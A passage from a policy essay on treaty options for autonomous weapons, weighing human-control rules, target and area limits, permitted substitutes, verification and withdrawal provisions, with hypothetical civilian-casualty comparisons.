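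A treaty is unlikely to set a number of seconds, though. The December 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which an army could interpret loosely. Türkiye has already stated on record that the new text does not require constant direct control or create a new legal standard for it. Attackers already have a duty to verify their targets, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) considers what that duty requires when a weapon selects the target. Negotiators could make control more concrete by requiring that operators see the target clearly, know why the software chose it and can refuse without penalty.

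A rule on targets and area would apply to every weapon that finds its own targets, whatever its software and whether or not a person approves each attack. Suppose the drones may attack only tanks and other vehicles that are military by nature, away from towns and for a few hours at a time. These limits leave 500 military and 20 civilian vehicles within the drones' reach. The one-second operator stops two mistaken attacks, and the drones hit 18 civilian vehicles. The army still wants to destroy the other 400 military vehicles, so it shells them and hits 30 civilian vehicles.

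| Rule | Civilian vehicles hit by drones | Civilian vehicles hit by shells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule and no approval | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban on attacks without human action | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Human control, with 30 seconds to decide | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Limits on targets and area | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Human control and limits together | 6 | 30 | 36 |

In this example, adding the limits to the human-control rule increases the total harm to civilians, because a careful drone operator would have spared more of them than the artillery did. If the shelling hit fewer than 12 civilian vehicles, the limits alone would do better than human control alone. The human-control rule could also lead to shelling if the army found thirty seconds too slow. Negotiators therefore need to know how armies would attack the targets that are off limits to drones. They could let drones attack some of these targets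 if a person had enough time to check each one.

### Saying which substitutes are allowed

The older treaties mostly left armies to choose their own replacements for banned weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty set no limits on the directed charges that Finland's army later chose as its first mines. The Chemical Weapons Convention did better by distinguishing police use of tear gas from military use.

A rule on autonomous weapons could list the substitutes it permits in the same way. It could allow software that steers a drone through jamming to a target a person has picked, so that armies would not have to send hundreds of extra drones that miss. It could also allow decision-support systems if someone checks how old the records are, looks at recent pictures and confirms that the site is still military, which might have revealed the school in Minab.

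However, a list of permitted weapons gives those weapons a kind of approval and soon goes out of date. Governments could review the list every few years, but a consensus rule would let any one of them block a change. Limits on decision support would also affect systems such as Maven, so the United States would be less likely to agree. The CCW experts' mandate covers weapons, and the December 2025 draft deals with operators who trust software too much only when the software is part of an autonomous weapon. It includes a request that states reduce that tendency "as much as possible". Governments may therefore need a separate agreement on targeting software, perhaps voluntary at first.

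### Armed groups, supplies and withdrawal

The ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to use autonomous weapons. Geneva Call could ask armed groups to renounce autonomous weapons that target people, as it does with mines. Groups would find this promise easiest to make now, while home-made autonomous weapons are still fragile and piloted drones usually work better. However, inspectors would have trouble seeing what software a group's drones were running, and a government at war with the group might object to anyone treating the group as a partner.

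Supply controls could help against groups that have not agreed to any limits, but only where a weapon needs something scarce. Mine exporters gave up their trade, but exporters of cameras, motors and small computers will not, because they have far more civilian than military buyers. Specialised sensors, large computing centres and the most capable AI models come from fewer suppliers. Controlling these would mostly affect complex weapons and decision support, and would hurt states without their own industry more than the states imposing the controls. The suppliers would also have to act together, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

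The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 show why notice periods matter. Article 9 of the CCW requires a year's notice, twice as long as the Mine Ban Treaty requires, and has a similar rule for states at war. A new protocol could require longer notice, but that may deter governments that fear a war from joining.

A delay before withdrawal takes effect would also achieve less with software than with mines. Finland must build factories to make mines, while an army with capable drones could prepare an update during its notice period and install it on the last day. Slow withdrawal would therefore work best alongside limits on development and testing. The December 2025 draft partly addressed this by barring states from making, buying, storing or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, although they could keep a few for training and for developing defences.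 This rule would not cover most of the drones discussed here, because an army could use them lawfully in some circumstances.

### What inspectors could check

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), suggest four ways to make limits on military AI easier to verify. States could accept intrusive inspections, restrict a weapon's physical features, restrict its observable behaviour, or control the computing hardware that AI needs. Restrictions on physical features and observable behaviour rely least on access to software.

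Inspectors could learn a good deal about human control by examining drones and counting their operators. They could check whether a drone has a camera and a radio link good enough to show an operator the target. If a unit sends out 500 drones and has two operators, who each take thirty seconds per target, approving one attack by every drone takes more than two hours. Few small battery-powered drones can stay in the air that long, so the unit must be planning to attack in smaller groups, rush the approvals or do without them.

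Drones could also keep a sealed record of each picture, each approval and the time between them. After a suspicious attack, investigators could see whether the operator had one second or thirty to decide. Armies would worry that the records would reveal their tactics. A government that controls the records can also withhold them or claim that the enemy destroyed the drone. Türkiye has said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The December 2025 draft relied on governments to investigate their own forces.

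Sealed hardware that accepts only approved updates would make it harder to change a drone's software after an inspection, but the owner has plenty of time to open the seal once the inspectors leave. This is less of a problem for rules on targets and area, because wreckage and satellite images often show what an attack hit and where. But this evidence does not show whether a person chose the target, so an army accused of an unlawful autonomous attack could say that a pilot had been flying the drone. Applying the limits to piloted drones as well would remove that excuse, but Russia and Ukraine both use these drones in enormous numbers and would be unlikely to agree.

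Monitoring what armies use instead would be easier. Members could report how they replaced a restricted weapon, and independent researchers could count casualties from piloted drones, artillery and targeting software alongside those from autonomous weapons. If researchers start before any rules take effect, they will have a baseline, which the studies of mines and cluster munitions mostly lacked. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India wanted a forum for comparing national practice. Neither proposed counting casualties, but both ideas would give governments a place to report replacements. Secrecy would limit what they report, as it did when Finland withheld its studies on mines.

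### Narrow rules and broad rules

A narrow rule attracts more signatures because it restricts armies less, but this also makes it easier to get around. Suppose autonomous weapons would injure 1,000 civilians a year. States responsible for 800 of those injuries sign a narrow ban, but 90 per cent of the harm returns through drones whose operators approve strikes with a quick press of a button. The ban prevents 80 injuries. A broader treaty also covers these drones, so only 30 per cent of the harm returns. Its members would have caused only 200 injuries, but the treaty still prevents 140 of them.

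In this example, the broad treaty prevents more injuries even though it has lost most of the states that matter. But if its members would have caused only 100 injuries, it would prevent 70, fewer than the narrow ban. This second case may be more realistic, because states that expect to need a weapon tend to stay out of treaties against it. Stigma could help the broad treaty by restraining some of the states outside it, but the mixed record on mines is a reason not to count on that.

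Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think campaigners made this problem harder by copying their earlier successes. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions. Those earlier campaigns could ask states to give up a particular kind of weapon. Autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon, so Rosert and Sauer recommend a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also recommend relying less on the argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since machines may improve, and more on the argument that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. A duty to keep human control would be harder to get around, but it is vaguer than a ban on mines, so a government could more easily deny breaking it.

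Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on what states will accept and can check. They reviewed past attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that a limit's success depends on how desirable and how feasible it is. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value compared with how horrible people find it. A limit is more feasible if it draws a clear line, states can verify compliance and only a few states need to cooperate. They consider a ban on all military AI unrealistic but think limits on particular uses could work. By these standards, the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people has a clear line and strong moral appeal, but it is hard to verify and many states would have to join. A general duty of human control has a much less clear line.

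Governments could split the rules between a legally binding agreement and a voluntary code. Switzerland told the September meeting that it was open to combining legally binding and politically binding parts. States could put the ban on targeting people in the binding agreement and the more detailed limits on area, duration and approval in the code, which they could tighten as they learned what armies were using instead. The agreement would be narrow enough to have some chance of attracting large military powers, while the code would cover more of the likely substitutes. An army could ignore the code without breaking the law, so this arrangement would reduce displacement only if governments were willing to criticise one another for ignoring it. Their muted response to the recent setbacks for the Mine Ban Treaty suggests they may not be.
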